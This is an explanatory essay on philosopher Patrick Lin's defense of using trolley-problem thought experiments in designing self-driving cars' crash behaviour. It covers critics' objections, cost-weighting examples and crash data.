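# Patrick Lin's defense of trolley-problem thinking about self-driving cars

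## The trolley problem, self-driving cars and Patrick Lin's part in the debate

Patrick Lin is a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo who writes on the ethics of new technologies. Since 2013 he has argued that designers of self-driving cars should think hard about crash dilemmas, in which a car cannot avoid all harm and its software must select who or what to put at risk. Most of the dilemmas in his writing are thought experiments, imagined cases deliberately simplified to test a moral principle or intuition. One adapts the trolley problem, which moral philosophers had been debating for more than forty years by 2013.

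### The trolley problem

The trolley problem began as a few lines in a paper about abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) asked readers to imagine the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot thought the driver should clearly steer toward the one man. She compared him with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages. The judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also trade one life for five, yet most people are appalled at the idea, and Foot wanted to know why.

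Foot answered by distinguishing negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. The driver owes a negative duty to all six men but cannot avoid injuring at least one of them, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one person to help others, and Foot argued that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them.

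Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem* that the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name. She also gave it the form most people now know. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) discussed a version in which the driver has fainted and a bystander next to a switch must choose what to do. If the bystander throws the switch, the trolley turns onto a side track and kills one workman; otherwise, it runs on and kills five.

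The trolley choice is morally different for a bystander than for the driver. A driver who fails to turn drives his trolley into five people and kills them, so he is choosing between killing five and killing one. A bystander who leaves the switch alone lets five people die, and he can save them only by killing someone. Thomson thought that he may throw the switch, so she rejected the principle that killing one person is always worse than letting five die. But she did not conclude that only numbers count, because she held that a surgeon must not cut up a healthy patient to supply organs to five dying ones, even though this would also kill one to save five. She wrote that "kill" and "let die" are too blunt to explain the difference.

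Philosophers still disagree about whether to turn the trolley. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Thomson changed her mind in 2008 and came to think that a bystander who would not turn the trolley onto himself may not turn it onto a stranger. Most philosophers still favor her earlier view. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, published as PhilPeople's *Trolley problem*, about 63 percent of 1,736 respondents accepted or leaned toward switching, and about 13 percent accepted or leaned toward not switching.

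Someone can approve of throwing the switch and still think that killing is worse than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test by the philosopher Frances Kamm, who puts five people on each track. If killing and letting die were morally equivalent, the bystander could either throw the switch or not. But he clearly has to leave the trolley on its current track. So the distinction can matter even to people who would sacrifice one to save five, which is all that Lin's use of it requires.

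### How Lin came to the subject

Lin directs the non-partisan Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which has studied the risks and social effects of new technologies since 2007, according to Cal Poly's profile page, *Patrick Lin*. His knowledge of cars came largely from engineers. In *Would You Pull the Trolley Switch?*, an article for The Atlantic, Davis (2015) described the work of Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who wanted ethical thinking to be part of his team's design process. According to the passage reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), Lin spent a year in Gerdes's lab and gave talks to Google, Tesla and others. In the abstract of an undated talk, *Ethics and Autonomous Cars*, Lin also listed meetings with Daimler, Nissan, the parts maker Bosch and the insurer State Farm.

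The trolley problem was usually among the first examples he used with these audiences, to show that better engineering alone cannot answer every question about how a car should behave. The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Santa Clara University, paraphrases him as saying that the problem is a great entry point for engineers with no background in ethics, but that its fame and whimsical tone can keep people from considering a wider range of dilemmas.

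Lin's main texts appeared over about four years, most of them in magazines. The earliest, *The Ethics Of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier*, came out in Wired on July 30, 2013, and much of it concerns statistics. Suppose self-driving cars halved the roughly 32,000 deaths on American roads each year. The net saving of 16,000 lives might consist of 20,000 people saved and 4,000 killed who would otherwise have lived, and Lin asked whether that trade is acceptable. He thought one could defend it, since nobody has a right never to be the victim of an accident. The article also describes a car that meets an oncoming school bus on a narrow road and swerves, killing its own passenger to spare some thirty children.

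In *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, published in The Atlantic in October 2013, Lin set out the trolley problem and argued that programmers bear more responsibility than drivers, because programmers have time to get the decision right while a driver has only a split second to react. Two more Wired articles followed in 2014. The May article's thesis is its title, *The Robot Car of Tomorrow Might Just Be Programmed to Hit You*, and the later one, *Here's a Terrible Idea*, is about cars with ethics settings that owners could adjust. Lin's fullest statement is the book chapter *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin 2016), which came out in a German volume in 2015 and in English a year later. In April 2017 he replied to his critics in Forbes.

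The website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society mistakenly credits Lin's two 2013 articles to Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who was a fellow there. Lin lists both as his own in his chapter, and the Atlantic article quotes Smith in the third person.

### The girl and the grandmother

Lin's chapter opens with a self-driving car in "some distant future". The car can swerve left and hit an eight-year-old girl, or swerve right and hit an 80-year-old grandmother. It is going fast enough to kill whichever one it hits. If it goes straight, it will kill both, so there is good reason to swerve, and the programmer has to decide which way.

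Many people would spare the girl because she has her life ahead of her, while the grandmother has had a full one and might even insist that the girl be spared. Lin grants that these are reasons, but points out that the professional ethics of the engineers who would write the software forbid acting on them. The 2014 code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had more than 430,000 members, committed them to treat all persons fairly and not to discriminate on grounds including race, religion, gender, disability and age. A film director may turn down an adult for a child's part because age is relevant to the job, but Lin sees nothing comparable in the crash. To him, choosing to hit the grandmother because she is old looks like the same wrong as choosing someone because of her religion. He also doubts that German law could permit a company to sell a car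 that did so, since the country's constitution begins with human dignity and the right to life.

The IEEE code of ethics contains no rule about crashes. Lin infers a limit on what software may do from the code's general pledge against discrimination, and he does so cautiously, writing that favoring younger people "seems to be" the kind of discrimination the IEEE prohibits. The inference is fair, since somebody would have to program that preference into the car deliberately.

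The obvious ways to avoid the choice are no better. A car programmed not to choose would kill two people instead of one, and for anyone who finds that tolerable, the example can be changed to add ten or a hundred pedestrians straight ahead. Choosing at random would treat the girl and the grandmother alike, but Lin finds it troubling to leave a death to chance when there may be reasons, however distasteful, to prefer one outcome. He offers no solution, and uses the case to show that a programmer could face a question that programming skill cannot answer.

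### From avoiding crashes to choosing among them

The example is based on a distinction Lin uses throughout, between crash-avoidance and what he calls crash-optimization. Crash-avoidance means braking, steering or slowing to prevent a collision. Crash-optimization means choosing the course of action likely to do the least harm in a crash. Lin argues that a car needs both because some collisions are unavoidable, as when an animal or a pedestrian darts out in front of a moving car.

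The least harmful action depends on whose harm the car is meant to reduce. If the car's first task is to protect its occupants, it should hit the lightest thing available, which is the girl in the opening case and on a highway would be a motorcycle or a Mini Cooper rather than a truck. If the task is to protect everyone else, which Lin calls "not an unreasonable imperative" given that the car's owner brought the risk onto the road, the car should steer for the heavier vehicle or for one with a good safety record, such as a Volvo SUV. Under both policies the software selects a class of objects to hit, which Lin compares to a targeting algorithm. He notes that the Volvo's owner would bear the burden through no fault except perhaps caring about safety. In practice a programmer would express such a policy as a cost function, a formula that gives each possible action an expected cost.

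### The trolley problem in a car

In the case of the girl and the grandmother, both die if the car holds its course. In Lin's car version of the trolley problem, holding course would kill five people but spare a sixth. A person driving an autonomous car in manual mode is about to run over five pedestrians, whether from malice or inattention. The car's crash-avoidance system detects the danger and forcibly takes control. It can swerve only to the right, where it hits and kills a single pedestrian.

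A consequentialist, someone who judges actions only by their results, will approve because one death is better than five. The opposing answer relies on the distinction between killing and letting die. As Lin explains it, you kill a person when your action is directly responsible for the death, so that without it the person would have lived. You let a person die when you fail to stop a process that you neither started nor controlled. Lin's argument requires only that a reasonable person could believe killing is worse, and the state of the philosophical debate supports this. He does not try to prove that the belief is correct.

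The difference could be expensive for a carmaker. Lin reasons that if a human is driving and the car does not intervene, the car merely lets the five pedestrians die, and the manufacturer is perhaps not responsible for their deaths. If the car takes control, the car and its maker become responsible for killing someone. Lin does not say so, but it follows that a company that wanted to limit its liability would have a motive to build a car that does not intervene and lets more people die.

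Lin doesn't say why the human is at the wheel to begin with, but Thomson's comparison of the driver and the bystander suggests a reason (this is a reconstruction). If the software had been driving all along, it would be in the position of Foot's tram driver. Going straight would count as killing five people, and the maker could not claim that it had only let them die. Starting in manual mode puts the software in the bystander's place. Other writers have been less careful about this distinction. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes the usual adaptation as one in which an automated vehicle replaces the trolley, its pre-programmed software replaces the bystander, and a road with barriers replaces the track. That mapping is wrong for a car that was already driving itself, because its software corresponds to the driver.

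The legal half of the argument is weaker than the moral half. Lin cites no statute or court decision for it, and he is right to qualify it with "perhaps". Foot had already observed that a man who lets his child starve may be convicted of murder, so letting someone die is no defense for a person who had a duty to act. Lin's chapter does not discuss whether a company has such a duty to a pedestrian when it sells a system that could prevent the death but sets it not to intervene.

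Lin thinks either design is defensible, and he is less interested in which one a company picks than in how it made the choice. Where several answers may be acceptable, much depends on how well a company can defend its own, so he wants manufacturers to debate and explain in advance the reasoning behind any algorithm that could decide who lives.

By the time of the Forbes article, a much larger project, the Moral Machine, had made crash dilemmas famous. This online survey, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shows visitors scenarios that are often variations on the trolley problem and records which of two destructive outcomes they choose. Critics often targeted the survey and Lin's cases together, although the survey collects preferences and Lin was asking what a manufacturer could justify. Lin acknowledged the most common complaint in remarks that Fortune (2016) reported,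 saying that people hate the trolley example "because it's so fake".

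## The objections that crash dilemmas are fake, rare or solved by braking

People who call crash dilemmas fake may mean that the cases are invented, that they almost never happen, or that a car could handle them by braking. Lin replies to each objection separately, and a good answer to one may not answer another.

### Invented cases

In January 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks ended a blog post, *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, with what he called a flame against the Moral Machine and a Newsweek article on the same theme. He asked readers how often they had been forced, while driving, to decide which group of people to hit and kill, and whether any of their friends or relatives had. He assumed that nobody had. Since human drivers never face this choice, he argued, self-driving cars won't either, and he called it "a made up question" with no practical impact for the foreseeable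 future. He cares about making the cars as safe as possible, which depends heavily on how well they perceive the many unusual things that turn up on real roads.

Lin's chapter answers the objection that crash dilemmas are made up, which is different from the objection that they never happen. Lin writes that scientists create unusual conditions to isolate a variable, as when researchers sent spiders into space to see how microgravity affects web-spinning. Pointing out that no spiders live in space would be a poor objection to that experiment. Likewise, the case of the girl and the grandmother can test a principle even if cars can't tell an eight-year-old from an 80-year-old. Lin adds that facial recognition and linked databases might one day let cars do this, but his defense doesn't depend on it.

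He made a similar point in November 2016 at a dinner during the Los Angeles Auto Show, where he spoke alongside Gerdes, by then chief technology officer of the US Department of Transportation. Nusca (2016) reported in *Can You Crash An Autonomous Car Ethically?* that Lin called ethics vitally important to these engineering problems but "not necessarily a literal translation of philosophical problems". So he was not telling engineers to program cars with the answer to the trolley problem.

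In his Forbes essay of April 2017, *Robot Cars And Fake Ethical Dilemmas*, Lin wrote, "We can't reject ethics because thought experiments are so fake." Robin K. Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, quoted that line and agreed with it in a 2020 post on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*. She also agreed with Brooks that the setup is absurdly artificial. But Brooks dismissed the question as irrelevant, and Hill thinks computer science needs such exercises. In her view, the trolley problem is for teaching and provoking thought, which an absurd case can do well. She rejects the expectation that carmakers will one day solve it on the way to a finished product.

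LaCroix (2022) argued in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that researchers misapply thought experiments when they use dilemmas to validate a decision-making algorithm, as if each dilemma had a correct answer to check the program against. This is a fair objection to testing cars this way, but it does not apply to Lin's use of the girl and the grandmother, which he presents as a dilemma without an easy solution.

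### What the spider analogy leaves out

Before applying a result about spiders in orbit to spiders in a garden, a researcher needs to explain how gravity affects web-building and give some reason to think that launch stress or strange lighting didn't cause the odd web. A programmer needs the same kind of argument before relying on an intuition about an artificial crash, and the analogy doesn't supply one.

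In Lin's case of a car that must hit either a girl or a grandmother, the car's speed, the certainty of death and the number of victims are the same either way, so the main difference is age. If age is an unacceptable reason for choosing a victim under those conditions, it is hard to see how a wet road or a blurred camera image would make it acceptable. The verdict should therefore carry over to real crashes, although Lin does not put the argument this way. The verdict that a car should swerve into one pedestrian to save five is less secure, because it depends on details that the story stipulates, such as the certainty that all five would otherwise die.

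The two kinds of experiment also measure different things, since researchers can photograph a web but must rely on people to report their intuitions after hearing a story. Lin himself warned in an NPR interview in November 2015, transcribed in WFAE's *The Ethics Behind Driverless Cars* (2015), that people's answers to surveys about crashes are not necessarily what they would choose in real life.

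*Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, a paper published by the US National Academies, points out that crash scenarios closely resemble trolley cases, so a skeptic has to identify the difference that makes the trolley cases useless. Calling them unrealistic is not enough. Anyone who wants to draw a design rule from a thought experiment also has to show that the rule still holds once the missing details are added back.

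Lin sometimes also defends his cases as realistic. In his 2014 Wired article on adjustable ethics settings, he called the car version of the trolley problem "a plausible scene", because some cars could already brake or change lanes by themselves. This is a claim about what happens on roads, so the spider example cannot support it.

### How rare is a forced choice?

In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Alphabet's self-driving car project, said its cars had never had to pick between "the baby stroller or the grandmother". Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* quotes him as adding that such a situation would usually mean "you made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier". He saw his job as preventing that mistake.

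The cars had driven millions of miles by then. Suppose the figure was three million. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, an event that has not occurred in *n* miles could still have a true rate of up to about 3/*n* per mile (with 95 percent confidence), so three million clean miles would be compatible with one forced choice per million miles. Brooks's question to his readers is an even weaker test. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for fifty years covers 600,000 miles, so if a forced choice arose once in 100 million miles, almost everyone's friends and relatives would never have faced one, but a large fleet running the same software would face them repeatedly.

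The record is now much longer. In September 2026 Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of the Google project, published an analysis of 271 million driverless miles through June of that year. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's claim of 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, noted that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists, but cautioned that the results depend on the method. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles also found that the cars crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

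If the 841 avoided crashes are 82 percent of the human total, human drivers would have had about 1,025 and Waymo's cars had about 185, or one in every 1.5 million miles. Anywhere from none to all of those 185 injury crashes could have followed a forced choice. The total counts a Waymo car rammed by another driver at a red light the same way as one that had to pick between two pedestrians. It also leaves out forced choices that injure no one, such as hitting an empty parked van to spare a cyclist. The mileage data are good evidence that crashes of every kind have become less frequent, which was Chatham's aim, but they don't show how often crash dilemmas occur.

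Brooks's view that the trouble lies with unusual roads has held up better than his arithmetic. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, attributes the ban to repeated incidents in construction zones. Those zones look much more like the roads Brooks had in mind than like anything in the Moral Machine. Yet a year earlier, Streetsblog USA's *The false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) still listed trolley-style questions among those that heads of self-driving firms hear most often.

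Chatham's point about earlier mistakes is sound engineering, but he qualified it with "usually", and the mistake need not be the car's. A pedestrian may step out without looking, or a stranger may have tied down a load badly. Even when the car's software is at fault, the car has to do something in the seconds that remain.

### Whether a general rule is enough

Lin answered the complaint about rarity in a 2013 Atlantic article. He wrote that people who call the odds minuscule are "missing the point", since programmers must tell the car how to act in "the entire range of foreseeable scenarios", including any that no human driver ever faces, and must give it guiding principles for the unforeseen ones.

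A rule such as "brake in lane" might already satisfy this demand, since it gives the car something to do in every situation, including those nobody has imagined, and Lin's mention of guiding principles leaves room for it. In the case of the girl and the grandmother, a car following this rule would kill both, although the programmer did not choose anyone by age and need not have considered such a case. The company could defend the rule by arguing that a simple rule the car can follow reliably may do the most good over all crashes, even if it does badly in an imagined one. Lin's argument shows that the company must be ready to give that defense, but not that it must write special code for choosing victims.

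Google had such a rule, which went further than braking. Chris Urmson, then head of the car project, described it in December 2015 in a Washington Post report that the Daily Herald reprinted as *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'*. The system worked hardest to avoid vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and lastly things that don't move. Without claiming that dilemmas are rare, Urmson called the trolley problem fun for philosophers, said that humans don't reason that way "in real time", and pointed out that his cars could not judge a convict's worth against a nun's.

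Yet Urmson's ranking already answers some crash dilemmas. A car that must hit either a cyclist or a truck will hit the truck. The ranking doesn't answer Lin's harder cases, at least as Urmson described it. The girl and the grandmother are both pedestrians, and so are the five people and the one person in the car version of the trolley problem. The ranking also doesn't take numbers into account. Giving no answer may be right for the girl and the grandmother, since Lin objects to choosing by age. For five against one, a programmer would have to add a rule or accept whatever the car does by default.

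General rules can also have flaws that only a concrete case reveals. Ethics Alarms' *Self driving car ethics* (2017) quotes a press account of a scheme in which a car would move away from a truck and closer to a smaller vehicle, on the theory that the smaller object is safer to hit. Lin replied by email that the smaller object "could be a baby stroller or a small child". The example exposes a flaw in the rule even if nobody expects that exact crash. Hill expects that if a marketable car does need such a decision, a software group will make it with help from lawyers and actuaries, and she doubts that the result will be "a triumph of ethics".

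### Reflexes and scripts

Lin also answers the complaint about rarity with an argument about responsibility. In the NPR interview, host Scott Simon said that society doesn't usually blame drivers who save themselves in a crash that kills others. Lin agreed, explaining that human drivers act on reflex. He said that programming a car, by contrast, means "pre-scripting the accident", which makes it deliberate rather than accidental.

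He also mentioned studies in which drivers about to crash turn away from the impact by reflex, which usually exposes their passengers to it. Few people would blame a driver for that, but a company that programmed its cars to do the same would have a hard time explaining it. So even if Urmson is right that humans don't deliberate in a crash, that doesn't excuse the programmer, who has time to think.

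Lin has overstated this point at least once. Stanford CIS's *Should a driverless car kill the kid or the retiree?* quotes him as writing that this premeditation "is the difference between manslaughter and murder". His own Atlantic article gives a reason to doubt the comparison. It describes a variant of the trolley problem in which you can stop the train only by pushing a large man in front of it, and explains that you would then intend his death, because the train must hit him for your plan to work. Someone who diverts the train merely foresees a death and would be delighted if the person on the side track escaped. Likewise, a programmer who tells a car to swerve around five pedestrians intends the swerve but not the death of the person it hits. Lin was more careful at the Fortune dinner, where he asked whether a programmed collision is even legal and said, "This is all untested law."

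### Why braking is not always the answer

Chatham said that in the remaining emergencies the answer is "almost always" to slam on the brakes. The car's information about what is directly ahead is more certain than its information about what lies to the side, and it can control hard braking more precisely than a swerve. He allowed for exceptions in "pretty extreme" situations.

Lin's chapter is about those exceptions. He grants that braking, or handing control back to a human, may be the best solution for now, but he thinks cars will need more options once they operate outside limited highway environments. He argues that steering around an obstacle, or driving over it if it is small, may be safer than braking when the road is wet or another car is tailgating.

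Lin gives no figures for the wet road, but a simplified calculation (an illustration, not his) supports his point. If *a* is the maximum rate at which the tires can change a car's speed or direction, a car moving at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop and about *v*√(2*w*/*a*) to move sideways by a width *w*. At 45 miles per hour on a dry road, with *a* at 8 meters per second squared, the car needs about 25 meters to stop and about 14 to move two meters sideways. With half the grip, it needs about 51 and 20 meters. At this speed, then, the car can steer around an obstacle in less distance than it needs to stop, and the difference grows as the road gets slicker.

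But steering helps only if the car has somewhere to go. Suppose a pedestrian darts out 15 meters ahead of that car on the dry road. The car cannot stop in time, but if the space beside it is empty, it can just get past and there is no dilemma. If a second pedestrian is standing in that space, the car has to hit one of them. Full braking would cut its speed to about 29 miles per hour before it reached the first pedestrian, while a swerve that used all the tires' grip would carry it into the second at close to 45. Chatham's rule therefore has some merit even in a real forced choice. Lin is right that some crashes are unavoidable, but his examples of bad braking mostly show that a car should be able to steer, since it has to choose between victims only if its escape route is also blocked.

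Lin's most ordinary example is the tailgater. His Atlantic article opens with an automated car that meets a branch poking into the road. A human would drift over the double yellow line to get around it, but the car stops dead because the law forbids crossing the line, and the drivers behind run into it. Real test cars were having similar crashes. According to the Daily Herald report, another driver had rear-ended one of Google's cars at low speed that November, without injuring anyone, and Techdirt cited a study that attributed many crashes to the cars' excessive caution. These crashes were mostly a nuisance, and a dented bumper is worth accepting to spare a pedestrian.

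Hard braking is more dangerous when the vehicle behind is larger. Nusca's report of the Fortune dinner begins with a couch that falls off a truck on a Los Angeles freeway. A big rig has been tailgating the self-driving car for a mile, so the car can't safely brake hard. An SUV on the left could probably take the impact, but a sedan on the right might not. Everything in the scene is ordinary, and Lin said that someone has to think about such decisions or program them in advance. Urmson's ranking would not help here either, since the car would be choosing between two vehicles.

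Lin considers the reply that braking might prevent most emergencies even if it makes a few worse, and answers by warning against "morality by math". This is a weak argument against braking, because a company has to adopt some policy, and the number of people a policy saves is surely one of the main reasons for choosing it. The warning is stronger against a company that considers only that number and ignores who bears the extra risk.

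Wet roads, tailgaters and people who dart out are hazards for any car, with or without a human driver. Lin's remaining argument, about handing over control, applies only to cars that let the driver look away but expect a person to take over when needed. In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, the software has to handle emergencies by itself. Lin cites simulation experiments suggesting that a distracted person may need up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the situation, while a typical accident allows 1 to 2 seconds to react. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers half a mile in 40 seconds. Brooks accepts this point in the same blog post that attacks crash dilemmas, writing that people often get much less time than they need.

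## The argument that edge cases reveal the values in routine driving

If crash dilemmas only helped programmers prepare for crash dilemmas, engineers could reasonably leave them for later. Lin's central argument gives them a wider use, because it concerns values that a car's software applies on every trip. It has four premises:

1. The software must rank the actions open to the car.
2. To rank them it needs weights, numbers that say how much each harm or risk to people, animals and property counts against the others.
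3. Science and engineering cannot supply the weights, so people must stipulate them.
4. Ordinary driving hides the weights, and forced choices expose them.

In the chapter, Lin states the first three almost in these words. He writes that a programmer must "assign costs or weights to various actions and objects", and that these values are not "discoverable by science or engineering". Engineers can estimate how likely a maneuver is to break someone's leg, but they cannot measure how many broken legs are as bad as one death.

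The fourth premise, that ordinary driving conceals a car's priorities, is a reconstruction. Lin comes closest to stating it in his talk abstract, where he proposes to "stress-test design principles" with unusual scenarios and find their possible failure points. However, some of his cases make little sense without this premise.

### A worked example

Routine driving can hide the weights a manufacturer gives to different people's deaths. In an invented example, a self-driving car is programmed to give a cyclist's death a weight of 1 and its occupant's a weight of 1.5, and to choose the action with the lower weighted risk. The car comes up behind a cyclist. If it keeps its lane, the cyclist faces a 2-in-a-million risk of death. If it shifts over, the cyclist is safe, but the occupant faces a 1-in-a-million risk. Multiplying risk by weight gives 2 millionths for keeping the lane and 1.5 millionths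 for shifting, so the car shifts, and an onlooker would call it considerate. In a crash where the car is certain to kill one or the other, the weighted risk is 1 for hitting the cyclist and 1.5 for sacrificing the occupant, so the car hits the cyclist.

The onlooker had learned very little from the shift. The car moves over whenever the weight it gives its occupant is less than twice the cyclist's, so a car with an occupant weight of 0.8 would also have moved over, and it would have spared the cyclist in the crash. Lin seems to favor the second car. Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI* quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't be unreasonable" to put a bicyclist's safety above a driver's.

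But some of the difference is still visible in ordinary traffic. If the cyclist's risk were 1.2 in a million, the first car would keep its lane and the second would still shift. Someone who knew the risks and watched enough cars pass enough bicycles could work out the weights. A forced choice makes the weights easier to notice, because when both deaths are certain, the outcome depends only on them. It is a poor way to measure them, though, since it shows only which of the two is larger. Using the crash to infer how a car behaves in traffic also assumes that the same weights apply in both, and a company could write separate code for emergencies.

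Noah Goodall, a scientist at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, identified values in ordinary driving without relying on edge cases. In Claims Journal's *Benefits of Self-Driving Cars Weighed Against Moral Issues* (2017), he pointed out that engineers already program a moral choice when they make a car slow down and leave space for a bicyclist. He worried that worst-case dilemmas draw attention away from such choices.

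Engineers have written down weights of this kind. In a Google patent described by road.cc, the car compares the information it would gain from a maneuver with the probability and "risk magnitude" of what could go wrong. A collision with a truck that is blocking the car's view has a magnitude of 5,000, and a head-on crash with another car has four times that magnitude. Crash statistics can inform that ratio, but somebody has to decide what it measures, including whether injuries to people in the other car count. The patent is evidence of how Google's engineers approached the problem, but not of the software any car on the road was running.

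### The deer and the two motorcyclists

Lin cites estimates that deer cause more than a million car accidents a year in the United States. He lists the factors that could affect how a car should respond to an animal in the road, including whether there is time to stop and whether a big truck is close behind. The response also depends on whether the animal is a squirrel, which may be safer to hit than to swerve around, a deer heavy enough to injure people in the car, or somebody's dog. A swerve to the right may end in a ditch or a tree and a swerve to the left in oncoming traffic, and it matters how many people are in each vehicle and whether they are children. Lin also includes the tires, the seat belts, any dangerous cargo and the distance to a hospital.

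Most of these are questions of fact that better sensors or maps could answer, but some depend on values. No sensor can determine how much risk to people is worth taking to spare a dog, or how to compare damage to a house with an injury.

Waymo has had to decide how its cars should respond to animals in the road. David Margines, its director of product management, told Berk (2024), in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, that the priority with large animals is to avoid them in order to reduce the risk of human injury. For chipmunks and birds, the software accounts for the danger of braking or dodging. The bioethicist Peter Singer told Berk that the goal should be to minimize harm to all animals, human and nonhuman, and that he feared programmers would favor humans and their pets. Because their priorities differ, Waymo and Singer could disagree about what a car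 should do for a fox even if they agreed on every stopping distance.

Lin's case of the two motorcyclists, for which he cites Goodall, is harder because even valuing lives equally leads to an unfair result. A car must swerve into one of two riders, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the crash would kill a rider with a helmet 40 percent of the time and a rider without one 80 percent of the time. A car that counts both lives equally and minimizes expected deaths will hit the rider who took the precaution of wearing a helmet.

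Lin objects that choosing to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet, because he is more likely to survive than one without, penalizes people for being responsible and might encourage some of them to leave their helmets at home. Some readers will prefer to hit the rider without a helmet because he was reckless. Lin replies that they are then judging what people deserve instead of minimizing harm, which is his point that the choice involves justice as well as numbers. His comparison of crash-optimization to targeting is fair in that both select what to hit, but weapon designers, unlike car designers, want their product to hit something.

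Lin's worry about incentives is the weaker part of the case. A helmet protects its wearer in every kind of crash, so a rider would be foolish to give one up because of a choice that a self-driving car will seldom make. But penalizing a rider for wearing a helmet is unfair however rarely it happens. A programmer could prevent this by forbidding the software to take helmets into account, but if the car then picked a rider at random, it would kill 0.6 riders on average instead of 0.4. A car's values therefore lie both in its weights and in which facts its formula may use, and the premise covers only the weights.

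### The school bus and the question of consent

In another of Lin's cases, your self-driving car is on a narrow cliffside road when a school bus with 28 children comes around the corner, partly in your lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or drive off the cliff and kill you. A collision would endanger 30 people, counting you and the bus driver. If each of them has a one-in-three chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 10, compared with one certain death if the car drives off the cliff. Someone who counts only deaths will choose the cliff whenever the average risk of dying in the collision is above 1 in 30.

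Lin then replaces the bus with a car carrying five people. Six people are now at risk, including you, and at a risk of one in ten the expected toll is 0.6 deaths, so your car should stay on the road. He calls these "the same average odds", although he had just used one in three for the bus. At one in three, the expected deaths from hitting the car would be two, and the cliff would still be the better choice. The example works if the risk is one in ten both times, because the expected toll is then three deaths for the bus collision and 0.6 for the car collision.

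All of this arithmetic gives every life a weight of 1. If the car instead gives its occupant a weight of *w*, the expected loss is 29/3 + *w*/3 for the bus collision at one in three and *w* for the cliff, so the car will hit the bus if *w* is above 14.5. (Lin doesn't do this calculation.) His preference seems to lie between equality and absolute priority for the occupant. In remarks reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies?*, he said that he wouldn't want his car to trade his life "just to save one or two others", but that putting his life above any number of victims seemed "plain wrong".

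Lin is most struck by the lack of consent in this case. A human driver with time to think might choose the cliff, and that could be noble, but it is different for a machine to sacrifice a passenger who never knew this was possible. Lin therefore wants companies to explain beforehand that self-sacrifice may be "a justified feature, not a bug". An explanation lets a buyer choose a different car, but the children on the bus have not agreed to whatever weights the company sets.

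Lin called letting owners choose the setting a terrible idea in Wired, though it might seem to solve the problem of consent. Big Think's *An Ethics Meter Next to the Odometer?* reports that when asked whether consumers should be given that responsibility, he answered "not at all". After Lin's Wired piece, The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need adjustable ethics set by owners* argued for owner settings in 2014, partly because they could shift liability from the carmaker to the owner. The options might range from treating everyone equally to protecting the owner above all others.

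His other arguments suggest why, though this is a reconstruction. The company would still decide which weights an owner could choose. An owner who picked "protect me first" would be deciding in advance how the car acts in an accident, as a programmer does, and the cyclists and pedestrians who would bear the risk would have no say in that choice.

### Rules that fail only in unusual cases

Hardly anyone would question the rule that a car should avoid a crash if it can do so easily and safely. Yet this rule provides the best support for the premise that ordinary driving hides a car's priorities. In Lin's example, your car has stopped at an intersection while children cross in front of it. It detects a pickup truck about to hit it from behind, which might give you whiplash. The car turns right to get out of the way, and the truck hits the children, killing a couple of them.

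Lin thinks the rule is probably right for most rear-end collisions. It fails here because whoever wrote it considered harm to the car and its occupant but not to the people the car was shielding. Nobody would notice the omission on an ordinary day, when nobody is in front of the car. Lin compares the maneuver to pulling away a shield that someone is holding against gunfire. He thinks a programmer who foresaw the deaths might be guilty of premeditated homicide, and one who didn't might be guilty of gross negligence.

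Careful wording may not fix such a rule. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has five principles for its software, and Berk reports that one requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Whether this principle forbids the car from moving out of the truck's way depends on whether moving would count as causing what the truck does next. That question is close to the old dispute about killing and letting die.

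Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's research lab, Google X, was blunter in 2014. In a remark quoted by Ethics Alarms, he said that if a car couldn't escape a collision, "it would go for the smaller thing." This rule protects the people in the car and sounds sensible when the choice is between a truck and a sedan, but Lin's reply about the baby stroller shows that it can endanger people outside the car. Chris Urmson later gave nearly the opposite ranking, in which Google's cars tried hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists. Thrun may have been speaking loosely. But if both men described the software accurately, Google had changed its mind about whom to protect, which is a judgment about values rather than physics.

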